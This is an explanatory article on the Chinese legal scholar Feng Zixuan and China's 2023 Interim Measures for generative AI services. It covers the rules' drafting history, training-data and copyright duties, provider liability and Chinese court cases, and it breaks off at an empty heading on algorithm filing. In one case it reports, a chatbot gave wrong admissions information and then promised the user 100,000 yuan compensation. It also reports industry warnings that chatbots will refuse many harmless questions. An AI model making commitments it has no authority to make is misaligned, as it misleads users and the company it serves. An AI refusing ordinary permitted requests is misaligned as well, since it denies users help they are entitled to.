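# Feng Zixuan on Generative AI, ChatGPT and China's 2023 Interim Measures

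## Feng Zixuan and the Chinese rules that met ChatGPT

Feng Zixuan (冯子轩) is a Chinese legal scholar who has written on the ethics and regulation of generative AI, meaning models and related techniques that can produce text, images, audio, video or similar content. The subject became urgent for Chinese lawyers after the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI did not open ChatGPT to users in mainland China, but Chinese companies soon announced similar services, including Baidu's Ernie Bot in March 2023. China's rules for such services, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the Interim Measures), took effect on 15 August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release.

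The Interim Measures joined two slightly older sets of rules, one on algorithms that recommend content and one on "deep synthesis", the Chinese regulatory term for technology that generates or alters text, images, audio or video. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, led the drafting of all three.

### Feng's field and writings

Feng's training is in administrative law, which governs what public authorities may order and how courts check them. A profile that Osgoode Hall Law School in Toronto published for a research visit in 2016–17 lists Feng as an associate professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law in Chongqing, with a master's degree in constitutional and administrative law and a doctorate from the same university. Before joining the faculty in 2011, Feng spent a year as an assistant judge in administrative litigation at Chongqing's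 High People's Court. The profile lists research on comparative administrative law, government regulation and environmental risk, and does not mention AI. According to the profile, Feng regards better regulation as a key part of Chinese government reform that can close the gap between public policy and enacted law.

The article on generative AI published under Feng's name is *生成式人工智能应用的伦理立场与治理之道:以ChatGPT为例* (roughly, "The ethical standpoint and the governance of generative AI applications: ChatGPT as an example"), in the first issue for 2024 of the journal of East China University of Political Science and Law. These details are unconfirmed, and only a shared name and university connect its author with the administrative lawyer of the Osgoode profile. The title covers both ethics (what stance to take towards the uses of generative AI) and governance (how to regulate them). It does not show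 the order of the argument, or whether Feng discusses the April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures, the final text from July, or both. The issue came out after the final text, but law articles often spend months in review, so Feng could well have started from the draft.

### How a chatbot produces its answers

Much of the legal difficulty comes from how these systems work. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2023), in *ChatGPT及生成式人工智能现状及未来发展方向* ("The present state and future directions of ChatGPT and generative AI"), begin by distinguishing two kinds of model. A discriminative model estimates p(y|x), the probability of a category given some data, such as the chance that an email is spam. A generative model estimates the joint distribution, p(x, y), so it can produce new examples as well as classify existing ones.

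Zhang and colleagues attribute ChatGPT's abilities to three techniques. The first is pre-training, in which the developer (whoever builds and trains the model) runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts its numerical parameters until it predicts well how a passage continues. The second is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare sample answers and the developer uses their preferences to push the model towards the kind of answer they favoured. The third is in-context learning, in which the instructions and examples in a user's prompt steer the model's output without changing its parameters. The model then generates its answer piece by piece, selecting each one according to the probabilities it has learned.

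For a lawyer, this means that many people contribute to a single harmful answer. Someone wrote the training text, and may hold copyright in it or be named in it. The developer chose the data, hired workers to rate answers and trained the model. A different company may be the provider, which uses the model to offer a service, perhaps through a programming interface. The user typed the prompt. A false statement in the output may also appear nowhere in the training data, in which case a regulator has no original page to order removed. Removing a document from the training data does not by itself remove its influence from a model already trained on it. The provider can filter the output, or somebody can train the model further, but neither remedy is certain to stop the model from repeating the falsehood in other words.

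### Three sets of rules in eighteen months

Chinese regulators were writing rules for online algorithms before ChatGPT reached the public. The CAC issued the algorithm recommendation rules on 31 December 2021 with the industry ministry, the public security ministry and the market regulator, and they took effect on 1 March 2022. They govern algorithms that select, rank or push online content, such as those behind a short-video app's feed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the rules require companies to file recommendation algorithms used in services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

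The deep synthesis rules are dated 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release. The CAC issued them with the same two ministries, and they took effect on 10 January 2023. They govern technology that generates or alters text, images, audio or video. Their best-known targets are face-swapping and voice cloning, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* identifies labelling and consent for synthesised likenesses as their main requirements. But the definition also included simulated dialogue, so China had rules whose wording covered chatbots before most Chinese officials could have seen one like ChatGPT.

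The CAC nonetheless published a separate draft for generative AI on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. The CAC and six other bodies, including the state planning commission and the ministries of education and of science and technology, issued the final Interim Measures on 13 July. *A Short Survey of Viewing Large Language Models in Legal Aspect* (2023) describes the Measures as covering services that use generative AI to provide content to the public within China, and warns against putting research prototypes or an institution's internal assistants in the same regulatory category by default. The final text explicitly excludes organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public.

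*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes China's regime as the only one in its comparison to have legislated for each generation of the technology as it arrived. The dates largely support this. The deep synthesis rules came early, but the regulator judged them insufficient within five months of ChatGPT's release.

### What changed between April and July 2023

The draft was much stricter on companies than the text that took effect, so a criticism that was fair in May 2023 could be out of date by August.

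Training data is the clearest case, although descriptions of it conflict. *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* (2024) reports that the data duties changed from obligatory requirements in the draft to guidelines in the final version. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* still lists lawful, good-quality training data among the final text's requirements. The wording of the two versions explains most of the disagreement. The draft required providers to be able to guarantee that their data were true, accurate, objective and diverse, which no company training on a large part of the internet could honestly do. The final text requires them only to take effective measures to improve the data in those respects. "Guideline" is a fair enough word for this duty of effort, but it is too weak for the duty to use data from lawful sources, which stayed binding.

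The CAC also relaxed the draft's rules on output. The draft required generated content to be true and accurate, while the final version requires providers to take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable. If a model produced unlawful content, the draft gave the provider three months to prevent a repetition through further training or similar means. The CAC dropped the deadline but kept the duty to correct the model. This was probably the most practical of the concessions, since no developer can promise that three months of retraining will rule out a given kind of answer. The CAC also replaced the draft's fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan with a reference to the penalties in existing statutes.

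*Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* finds a tension in the Interim Measures between containing the technology's risks and fostering its development. The changes between April and July mostly favour development. The new co-issuers may be part of the reason, since several of them are responsible for economic planning and research policy.

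According to *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example*, the final text of the Interim Measures also introduced the term "foundation models" for the general-purpose models on which other companies build their services. The term matters somewhat for how responsibility is divided, but the rules were still directed mainly at the provider, the company that deals with the public.

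### The legal rank of the rules

All three sets of rules are departmental rules, made by ministries and agencies of similar standing, rather than statutes. In China, the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass statutes, which rank below only the constitution. The State Council, the central government, adopts administrative regulations, which rank below statutes but above departmental rules. The word "interim" in the title of the Interim Measures also marks them as provisional.

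The Interim Measures are a departmental rule. Under China's Legislation Law, such a rule may not take away rights or add duties without a basis in a statute or an act of the State Council. The Interim Measures therefore open by citing existing statutes, including the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. If no statute or administrative regulation sets penalties, a departmental rule can create only warnings, public criticism, or fines up to a limit set by the State Council.

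It also matters in court. When a company or a citizen challenges an official decision, judges must decide on the basis of statutes and regulations but only "refer to" departmental rules under the Administrative Litigation Law, so they have some room to disregard a rule that conflicts with higher law. Whether the CAC had a sufficient statutory basis for a particular duty on AI companies is therefore an open legal question, and it falls within Feng's field.

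The advantage of the lower tier is speed. The CAC went from draft to final text in three months, without a legislative vote. A general statute on AI is taking far longer. The State Council put one on its legislative agenda in 2023, but it had still not passed by autumn 2026, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

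## Feng's ethical position and account of content and data risks

The title of Feng's article alone does not establish which principles Feng defends, which risks Feng identifies, or whether Feng treats ethics as a basis for law, a supplement to it or a substitute for it. Other Chinese legal scholars wrote on the same questions in 2023 and 2024. Their arguments show which positions were open to a scholar in Feng's field but are not evidence of Feng's views.

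### Ethics before law, or beside it

Zhi and Liu (2024), in *伦理先行* ("Ethics First"), argue that a national statute on generative AI would be premature. They say existing Chinese law already sets a minimum standard for safety, the technology's direction is highly uncertain, and some of the security risks under discussion may be manufactured anxiety. They want engineers, companies, social organisations, the public and regulators to work out shared norms in practice, which legislators would later adopt once there was enough experience.

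The obvious weakness is enforcement. A company that spends months cleaning its training data may fall behind a competitor that does not. Zhi and Liu want governance to be "incentive compatible", an economists' term for rules that each participant does best by following. Reputation can supply that incentive when a failure is visible, as when a chatbot insults its users, but it works poorly for failures that outsiders cannot see, such as personal records in a training set.

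Jiang and Liu (2024), in *论数字伦理体系的建构* ("On the construction of a digital ethical system"), give ethics a more permanent place. Jiang Bixin, a former vice-president of the Supreme People's Court, and Liu argue that a system of digital ethics can help overcome the limits of legal norms. They would apply ethical review throughout a technology's life and give the affected groups a real part in it. Such ethics would still be useful after legislation, because a chatbot designed to keep a lonely user talking for hours, for example, might break no rule on content.

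*China's Legal Practices for Challenges of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), which despite its title deals mostly with generative AI services, makes trustworthiness the first ethical principle and divides it into four properties of a system. Stability means that the system still answers correctly when its input is noisy or an attacker has tampered with it. Interpretability means that people can understand its decisions. Privacy protection means that it does not leak information about individuals or groups, and fairness means that it treats different groups equitably. But the article later concedes that regulators cannot feasibly demand more transparency from generative models, because transparency becomes harder to achieve as the number of parameters grows. Developers can therefore achieve interpretability only partly at present, and a law that made all four properties conditions for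 release would keep every large model off the market.

Shen, in *The Risks and Governance of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, wants ethics and legislation at the same time. Shen starts from the "Collingridge dilemma", which comes from David Collingridge's 1980 book on the social control of technology. While a technology is new, society can easily change it but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are known, the technology is entrenched and hard to change. Shen would have developers build fairness, justice and harmony into the design of algorithms. The state would set up an AI security committee and would review systems before they reach the market. This review is subject to the dilemma it is meant to solve, because reviewers would have to foresee effects that Collingridge thought nobody could foresee while a technology is new.

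Chinese regulators acted while scholars still disagreed, and at least part of Chinese AI ethics was already binding procedure when the ethics-first argument appeared in print. Trial measures on ethics review in science and technology took effect on 1 December 2023 and require an additional expert review for developing algorithms able to mobilise public opinion. A later set of interim measures covers AI ethics review specifically. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* describes these measures as turning ethics into a service that organisations can supply and outsource. The measures cite the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress as the statutory basis that a departmental rule needs.

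### The data that go in

*论生成式人工智能的法律风险与治理路径* ("On the legal risks and governance of generative AI"), an article in a Beijing Institute of Technology journal, identifies personal information and copyright as the main legal risks of training. It argues that a model's performance depends on the size and quality of its dataset, so data rules must fit how training works and the law should allow wider reasonable use of copyrighted works and personal data that are publicly available.

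The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, already partly achieves this. It usually requires consent or another listed ground for processing personal information, but it lets a company process information that people have made public, "within a reasonable scope", unless they refuse. The law does not specify whether training a commercial model falls within that scope. For example, someone who posts a phone number to sell a bicycle expects buyers to read it, but would probably be surprised to find it in a chatbot's answer.

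Deletion is harder. Where deleting personal information is technically difficult, the statute requires the company to stop all processing except storage and security. If a court applied this rule literally to a trained model, the company might have to withdraw the model. The court would first have to decide whether a model's parameters contain personal information, a question lawmakers had little reason to consider when they wrote the statute.

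Conversations with users are valuable for training the next model, but China's rules on mobile apps do not accept better service or new products as a sufficient reason to collect personal information. *China's Legal Practices for Challenges of Artificial General Intelligence* observes that this strictness protects privacy but also restricts the supply of training data, and does not settle how to balance the two.

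Copyright leaves less room, because China's Copyright Law lists the uses that need no permission, among them private study, quotation and limited copying for teaching or research. None of them comfortably fits a company that copies millions of works to build a commercial product. The list ends with other circumstances laid down in statutes and administrative regulations. The Interim Measures are neither a statute nor an administrative regulation, so the CAC could not have used them to create an exception for training. Only the legislature, the State Council or the courts could allow the wider use that the Beijing article favours. In 2011 the Supreme People's Court told judges that they may allow an unlisted use in special cases where technical innovation requires it, after weighing factors such as the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the work.

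Whether the law should be widened depends largely on what licensing would cost and who would bear the loss without it. A developer cannot negotiate with millions of authors whose individual contributions are worth very little, but those authors are supplying material for a product that may compete with them. *China's Legal Practices for Challenges of Artificial General Intelligence* frames the choice with two "tragedies" from property theory. They are the tragedy of the commons, in which everyone overuses data because nobody's rights in it are clear, and the tragedy of the anticommons, in which nobody can use the data because too many owners each hold a veto.

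Shen would go further than the Beijing article and compel private companies to open their data for the public good. That might help smaller developers, who have no platform of their own to supply data. But much of a platform's data is its users' posts and personal details, so compulsory sharing would bring back the consent problem on a larger scale.

Adding more training data does not necessarily improve its quality. *China's Legal Practices for Challenges of Artificial General Intelligence* points out that training collections are predominantly in English and Chinese, which leaves speakers of smaller languages with a weaker service. It recommends that providers regularly review their data, remove discriminatory content and use a broad enough range of sources. The last two tasks can conflict, because a crude filter for abusive words also removes text in which the targets of the abuse discuss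 it, leaving them even less well represented.

### The answers that come out

False statements are the risk most closely tied to the technology. The Beijing article attributes them to "hallucination", the usual name for fluent output that has no basis in fact. Pre-training favours likely continuations, which can be false. Zhang and Hua (2024), in *生成式人工智能的法律风险及其规制* ("The legal risks of generative AI and their regulation"), argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback may also worsen the production and spread of false information.

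This is plausible. The people who compare sample answers often cannot check every fact, and they may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. But developers also use this technique to teach models to admit when they don't know something. The effect therefore depends on what developers tell raters to reward and whether raters have time to check the answers. A regulator acting on Zhang and Hua's argument would do better to examine the rating instructions than to discourage the technique.

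For content risks, the Beijing article recommends a system of continuing feedback and evaluation based on "constitutional AI", a training method that the American company Anthropic published in December 2022. The developer writes a set of principles. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against one of the principles and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices replace much of the human feedback.

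The method works better for harmful content than for factual errors. A model can often detect that a draft is insulting or gives instructions for a crime, because the evidence is in the draft. It cannot reliably detect a false date, because the model that checks the date may have learned the same error. Evaluating factual claims requires an outside source, such as a database or a human expert. The article's case for continuing evaluation after release is stronger. Developers update their models and users keep finding new prompts, so a single review before launch, of the kind Shen proposes, would soon be out of date. Prior review can still catch problems before anyone is hurt, and a regulator could use both.

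Bias can enter at several stages. *China's Legal Practices for Challenges of Artificial General Intelligence* distinguishes bias that developers introduce, through discriminatory factors or badly set parameters, from bias in the feedback used to improve the system. The training text is a third source, and probably the hardest to correct, because stereotypes are spread across millions of ordinary sentences. A model that has learned them might praise women for kindness and men for ability when writing job references. No single reference would look unlawful, and the pattern would appear only when someone compared many of them.

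Misuse is different because someone intends the harm. The same article discusses forged academic papers and rumours invented to attract web traffic. Neither is new, but generative AI makes both easier to produce. The article adds that distrust may spread to material made without AI. In the spring of 2023, police in Gansu province detained a man on suspicion of using ChatGPT to write false reports of a fatal train crash, which he had posted for advertising income. The Interim Measures did not yet exist, and the police relied on an older public-order offence.

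The Beijing article also lists loss of control through "emergence", meaning abilities that appear as models grow larger and that their developers did not plan. This worries lawyers because liability usually depends on fault, and fault depends on what a person could have foreseen. *China's Legal Practices for Challenges of Artificial General Intelligence* cites Andreas Matthias, who in 2004 used the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which a machine learns behaviour that neither its maker nor its operator could predict. The gap is narrower for chatbots, because developers know that some of the output will be false even if they cannot foresee which sentences, and that knowledge is enough to support a duty to take precautions.

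A Chinese court has since reasoned similarly. In a case reported in January 2026, a user received wrong information about a university from a chatbot. When the user objected, the chatbot's output included a promise to pay 100,000 yuan if the information proved false. The user sued the provider. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that the promise did not bind the company and that ordinary fault liability applied. It dismissed the claim because the company had warned users about errors and taken reasonable steps to reduce them.

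### How much of this was new to the law

Lawyers disagreed about how far existing law covered these risks. Yuan (2024), in *生成式人工智能治理的法律回应* ("The legal response in governing generative AI"), argues that the new problems in intellectual property, crime and data use exceed what current law can regulate. Yuan also sees private technology capital becoming the real holder of power in the digital world, and criticises regulators for concentrating on algorithms while neglecting the overall duties of the companies behind them. By contrast, two practising lawyers, Wang and Zang (2023), writing in *A Quick Glance at China’s First Regulatory Endeavour on Generative AI* on the day the Interim Measures came into force, found that the Measures mostly applied existing legal requirements and added few substantial obligations beyond the rules on algorithms and deep synthesis.

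Wang and Zang's argument is stronger where harmful output has an identifiable victim. The Civil Code protects reputation and already forbids using forged images to infringe a person's right to their likeness. Copyright law has also been applied to the output of these systems. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held a company liable because its service generated pictures resembling Ultraman, a Japanese television hero, and ordered it to pay 10,000 yuan. But the court refused to order the removal of Ultraman material from the training data, because the company had bought access to another company's model and had not trained it.

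That refusal supports part of Yuan's argument. The company being sued could not repair the model, and the developer, which could, was not a party to the case. A law applied to one defendant and one output at a time does not easily reach the developer, which is roughly what Yuan means by the missing duties of responsible parties. Chinese law also covers bias poorly. China has no general statute against discrimination, and the Personal Information Protection Law deals with unfair automated decisions about individuals, such as charging one customer more than another, rather than stereotypes repeated across many answers.

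Sorting the risks this way still assumes that a list of risks is the right place to begin. *中國人工智能立法* (2026) ("AI legislation in China"), an essay in a Hong Kong journal, disputes that. It acknowledges concerns about discrimination, privacy and unclear responsibility, but argues that many of these risks come from a single mismatch between 能 and 智, roughly a system's power to act and its intelligence. It calls on legislators to match both to the task. The proposal has some force for generative AI, where the same false sentence is harmless in a short story and dangerous in medical advice. It is less helpful on training data, because a developer that copies a novel without permission has done so regardless of the finished model's task.

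## What developers and providers must do

The duties in the Interim Measures begin when someone uses generative AI to offer a service to the public in mainland China. The provider is then responsible for what the service generates and for the data and human labour that went into the model, even if another company trained it.

### Whom the Measures bind

Article 2 exempts development and internal use, so a bank that gives its staff a chatbot for drafting memos is outside the Measures, but they apply if it offers the same chatbot to customers on its website. The Measures also cover services offered from abroad. If such a service breaks the rules, Article 20 directs the CAC to have the relevant organisations take technical or other measures against it.

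The April draft was less clear about research. In DigiChina's Stanford-hosted translation, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the draft applies to research and development as well as to public services. The Chinese sentence can also be read more narrowly, as covering research only when it leads to a public service. The lawyers Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *平衡与发展* ("Balance and development"), say that the explicit exclusion in the final text greatly reduced the burden on model research and reassured companies that wanted AI tools for internal work. The exclusion is less helpful to a developer that plans to launch a public service, because Article 7 regulates how providers handle training data. A company that kept no record of its sources while it was exempt will struggle to reconstruct one before launch.

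The Interim Measures leave unclear whether they cover services sold only to other businesses. Under Article 22, a company that offers its model through a programming interface is a provider, but Article 2 requires that the service reach the public. A developer whose only customers are companies could argue that it does not serve the public, although its customers' users plainly are members of the public.

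### Training data and the people who label it

Article 7 requires providers to use data and foundation models from lawful sources, respect other people's intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using any personal information. They have only a duty of effort on data quality, as described earlier.

The copyright clause also changed. The draft required that training data contain no content that infringes intellectual property rights, while the final text forbids providers to infringe rights that others lawfully hold. The new wording leaves room for a court to decide that some copying for training is lawful, but it also leaves providers unsure what is allowed. Angela Huyue Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the Measures prohibit infringement in training without defining it, so judges or legislators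 must define it later.

A later, more specific national standard describes procedures for keeping personally identifiable information and copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has explicit permission, according to *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The translators doubt that the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

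Article 8 covers annotation, in which people label data for a model to learn from. Providers must write clear and workable rules for annotators, train and supervise them, and check samples of their work. The article seems to cover rating sample answers for reinforcement learning, so it bears on the fear that raters reward confident mistakes. The final text is stricter here than the draft, which did not mention supervision or a general assessment of annotation quality. Article 19 requires providers to explain their annotation rules, their algorithms and the sources, size and types of their training data when a regulator inspects them. Officials must keep what they learn confidential.

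### Producer of the content, keeper of the conversation

Article 9 makes the provider responsible as a "producer of online information content". The phrase comes from 2019 CAC rules, which apply it to people and organisations that make, copy or publish material online, as distinct from the platforms that carry it. A video site is usually a platform for its users' clips, but a chatbot company can't point to the user as the author of an answer, since the user typed only a question.

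The draft made the provider responsible as the producer of whatever its product generated. The final text adds "in accordance with law", which ties the duty to existing rules on producers. Neither version specifies whether a producer for the regulator's purposes is also a producer when an injured person sues. Yang (2024), in *生成式人工智能服务提供者间接侵权责任的承担与限制* ("The assumption and limitation of indirect infringement liability of generative AI service providers"), argues that providers are both content producers and platform managers. In Yang's view, a provider that fails in its duty to review content should normally bear only "supplementary" liability, which in Chinese law means covering a suitable share of what the main wrongdoer does not pay. The provider could then recover that money from the wrongdoer. A provider that knew or should have known of the infringement would be jointly liable.

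This works well when a user deliberately makes and posts a defamatory picture. It works less well when a user asks an innocent question and the chatbot generates a false claim that a real person committed a crime. In that case, there is no other wrongdoer whose primary liability the provider's could supplement.

Article 9 also requires a service agreement with each registered user. The corresponding article in the draft required users to give their real identities. The CAC removed that requirement from the Measures, although the Cybersecurity Law still requires many online services to check users' identities.

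Under Article 10, providers must disclose the intended users and uses of their service and take effective measures against over-reliance or addiction among minors. The April 2023 draft would have protected users of every age. A University of Cologne blog post describes newer measures that the CAC and four other agencies issued on 10 April 2026 for "anthropomorphic" services, such as AI companions. These measures cover adults too, because their scope depends on whether a service offers sustained emotional interaction rather than on the user's age. They also treat emotional dependence as a risk in its own right.

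Under Article 11, providers may not collect unnecessary personal information, unlawfully keep inputs and records that identify a user, or unlawfully pass them to others. They must also respond to requests to see, copy, correct or delete personal information. The draft also forbade providers to build profiles of users from their conversations unless another law allowed it. Zhang counts the loss of that ban among the concessions to industry. Because the final version prohibits only "unlawful" retention and sharing, what a provider may keep or share depends on the Personal Information Protection Law. Article 11 does not state whether a provider may train its next model on users' conversations, but Article 7 would require consent or another legal ground where they contain personal information.

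### When the output is unlawful

Under Article 14, a provider that discovers unlawful content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through further training or other measures, and report the matter to the authorities. The CAC dropped the draft's three-month deadline for retraining and narrowed what triggers these duties.

The draft's duty applied to any content that failed to meet the draft's requirements, including the requirement that output be true and accurate. A wrong date for a battle would therefore have triggered the three-month deadline. Article 14 applies only to unlawful content. The list of forbidden content was also narrowed, from "false information" in the draft to false and harmful information that statutes or administrative regulations prohibit. An ordinary factual error therefore does not trigger Article 14, though the softer duty on accuracy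 remains.

The final text adds a duty to report, which also covers users' conduct. If a provider finds someone using the service for illegal activity, it must warn them, restrict functions, or suspend or terminate the service, and it must keep the records and inform the authorities. The draft would have made suspension or termination compulsory, and for a wider range of conduct, including breaches of business ethics and "social virtue". The final text is therefore more lenient towards users, apart from the duty to report them.

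Article 15 requires providers to set up an easily accessible channel for complaints, publish a procedure with time limits, and reply to complaints. If a provider breaks any of these duties and no statute sets a penalty, the authorities can warn it, criticise it publicly and order it to correct the fault. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. The CAC dropped a fine that was in the draft, but suspension is a far greater threat to a large company than that fine.

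### Dividing the duties between developer and provider

It is unknown how Feng would divide these duties between developers and providers, or which of them Feng approves of or finds lacking. Yulu Pi's *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance* (2024) finds that the Measures hardly divide duties between the two.

Often one company trains the foundation model, another may fine-tune it (train it further on narrower material), and a third builds the app that people use. The deep synthesis rules distinguished service providers from "technical supporters", the companies that supply the underlying technology. The Interim Measures call all of these companies providers. Pi gives the example of a company that connects its app to ChatGPT through OpenAI's programming interface. Article 4 requires this company to prevent discrimination in the design of the algorithm and the choice of training data,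 but it has access to neither. A company that rents a Chinese developer's model would be in the same position.

Pi expects that regulators will find it hard to hold anyone accountable, and that small companies that adapt models may carry burdens that belong with the large ones that own the data and computing power. In the European Union, the Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act put the main obligations on whoever adapted a model for a high-risk use. Later amendments added duties for the developers of foundation models, including identifying foreseeable risks, testing the model and supplying the documentation that companies further down the chain need. The Act as adopted in 2024 kept separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. Pi wants China to replace "provider" with two categories, upstream model developers and downstream deployers. Developers might have to release new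 models in stages, first to security researchers and a few others, and deployers would pass on the problems that users report.

The criticism of the wording is sound, but the practical gap is probably smaller than it looks. A developer that also runs a public chatbot, as Baidu does, is itself a provider and cannot disclaim responsibility for its training data. A smaller company that uses another developer's model can negotiate for information and help in its contract, though it may have little leverage. It can also choose a foundation model from a lawful source, as Article 7 requires, but how to establish that a source is lawful is uncertain. Pi suggests that a model's appearance in the CAC's filing records might be proof, and notes that the status of foreign models such as Meta's LLaMA, which anyone could download, was unclear. The Measures are hardest to apply to the developer of a downloadable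 model. It may offer no service at all, in which case it is not a provider and every duty falls on the companies that use its model.

### Too heavy or too light

Zhang reports that industry experts warn China's rules could hold back innovation, because they burden companies with obligations on content, data protection, intellectual property and ethics all at once. Chinese technology workers joked that the requirement to uphold "core socialist values" meant they had to teach machines how not to speak as well as how to speak. Because a chatbot can receive any question in any wording, a company that wants to be safe will make it refuse many harmless ones.

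Zhang holds nearly the opposite view, that the Measures offer the public little protection and mainly help the industry. Like Wang and Zang, Zhang finds that most of the duties repeat existing law. The Measures exempt research and business tools, and only services able to influence public opinion need a security assessment and algorithm filing before launch. The softer wording on accuracy replaced a strict duty with one closer to a negligence standard, under which a company is at fault only if it failed to take reasonable care.

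Zhang borrows the American legal scholar Richard McAdams's idea of law's "expressive" power to explain why a government would issue such rules. Apart from its penalties, a law can change behaviour by conveying information and by giving people a common point around which to coordinate. Investors had reason to want information in 2023, because the economy was weak and a regulatory campaign between 2020 and 2022 had cut the value of China's large technology companies by more than a trillion dollars. Zhang reads the retreat from the April draft as a sign that officials who favoured AI development had prevailed over those who wanted tighter control. The sign was credible because several ministries had bargained over the text. The Chinese state also has its own reasons to be lenient, since it invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys from them. Zhang worries that leniency will delay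 a response to serious harm until after an accident.

The two assessments concern different duties, so they conflict less than they seem to. Rules on political content can be expensive for a company without protecting a person whose medical details appear in an answer. Zhang acknowledges that the CAC's main work is cybersecurity and control of information, which would explain why the Measures are most demanding in those areas.

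Still, "little protection" understates the provisions on complaints and personal information. Pi reads the same text as strongly emphasizing user protection, and cites users' right to complain to the company and to the authorities. However, the Measures give an injured person no separate right to compensation, so the strength of that protection depends on how the authorities respond and how courts interpret the duties. Zhang wrote before most of the court decisions and before the 2026 rules on AI companions, which are hard to describe as a signal of leniency.

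### The duty of care in court

The Guangzhou case about pictures of Ultraman shows how a court can use the Measures as a standard of care. Linklaters' *China* dates the judgment, the first in China on copyright infringement by AI output, to 8 February 2024. The court found that the company had no proper channel for complaints, had not warned users against infringing other people's rights and had not labelled its pictures as AI-generated. Article 15 requires the complaints channel, and all three failures helped to establish that the company was at fault and owed damages. The court also told the company to filter prompts so that ordinary requests for Ultraman would no longer yield infringing pictures. The company could filter prompts but could not repair a model that another company had trained, so the judge made part of the distinction between developer and provider that Pi finds missing from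 the Measures.

A second Ultraman case involved a platform whose users uploaded pictures of the character, trained small add-on models on them and shared the results. The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled against the platform on 25 September 2024, and a higher court upheld the judgment on 30 December, according to CMS, an international law firm. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, explains that the court held the platform liable for contributing to its users' infringement because the pictures were clearly recognisable and the platform had failed to take the necessary preventive measures. The platform had not made or distributed the infringing pictures itself.

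The Guangzhou court treated a company as a direct infringer, while the Hangzhou court treated one as an accessory. The facts partly explain the difference, since only the Hangzhou users supplied the pictures and trained the add-on models. Xiong (2025), in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任* ("The copyright liability of generative AI platforms"), argues that the deeper cause is that China's rules on generative AI do not clearly separate providing content from providing a service, so courts must choose between two bodies of law. Xiong would treat the platforms as service providers and extend to them, by analogy, the "safe harbour" that protects a website if it acts promptly on complaints. Platforms might then have to change a model's parameters if a particular prompt reliably reproduced an infringing work. That condition is sensible because a developer can test a repeatable fault and check whether retraining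 has removed it.

The Hangzhou Internet Court considered accuracy in the case of the chatbot that "promised" 100,000 yuan. The chatbot acknowledged the error only after the user supplied the university's own admissions information, and then suggested suing in that court. The user claimed 9,999 yuan, according to 浙江法治报 (2026), a legal newspaper in Zhejiang province. The company replied that a model's output is not a declaration of its own will, that it had taken due care and that the user had suffered no actual loss.

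On the promise, the court held that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot act as a company's messenger, agent or representative. That seems right for a general chatbot, which can produce a promise about anything. But a shop that uses a chatbot to explain its refund terms has chosen to communicate with customers that way, so a court could reasonably hold the shop to the chatbot's answers.

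The choice of liability rule mattered more for the industry. The court classed the chatbot's answers as a service, so the user had to prove fault and harm. If it had classed them as a product, the company could have been liable for a defect without being at fault. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) reports that the company met its duty of care with accuracy measures common in the industry. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, describes the courts as strict on illegal content and transparency but pragmatic about accuracy. The final text of the Measures strikes much the same balance.

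A standard based on common industry practice is weak if every company checks its output poorly, because a court will then measure each company against that poor practice. Regulators can raise the norm through technical standards, but a judge deciding a claim for 9,999 yuan is unlikely to do so.

A provider may not have to pay much even if a claim against it succeeds. Xu (2025), in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿* ("On damages for infringement by providers of generative AI services"), argues that damages for violations of personal rights, such as reputation and privacy, should stay low because the provider is merely negligent and a private conversation usually reaches few people. Xu would have the provider send a correction to the users who saw the false statement, or publish one on a dedicated page. A correction that reaches the right readers may be worth more than a small payment to someone a chatbot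 has called a criminal. But the model can repeat the falsehood in thousands of separate conversations, and that person has no way to know how many.

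## Filing, security assessment and the overlap with earlier rules

The main check before launch is Article 17 of the Interim Measures. It requires providers of services with "public-opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms, but it does not define that phrase. It refers to the algorithm recommendation rules for filing, and only to "relevant state provisions" for the assessment. In practice, the CAC also reviews the whole generative AI service, a step the article does not mention.

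### Which services meet the test

The test is older than all three sets of rules. CAC rules from 2017 on new technology in online news already graded products by their influence on opinion and their capacity to mobilise people. Rules from 2018 extended the test to online services in general. They covered services such as forums, chat rooms, short videos and livestreams, as well as any other service that gives the public a channel for opinions or can mobilise people for a particular activity.

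These are mostly places where people address one another. A chatbot that answers one person in private fits the description less well, although its developer's choices shape the answers that millions of people receive and can post elsewhere. Officials seem to read the test broadly. In its filing guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, the Guangzhou city government tells every company that supplies online information through recommendation algorithms to file them, although the rules limit that duty to services that meet the test. A company whose tool only removes the background from product photographs has a decent argument for exemption, but a cautious one would ask the regulator before relying on it.

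### Algorithm filing

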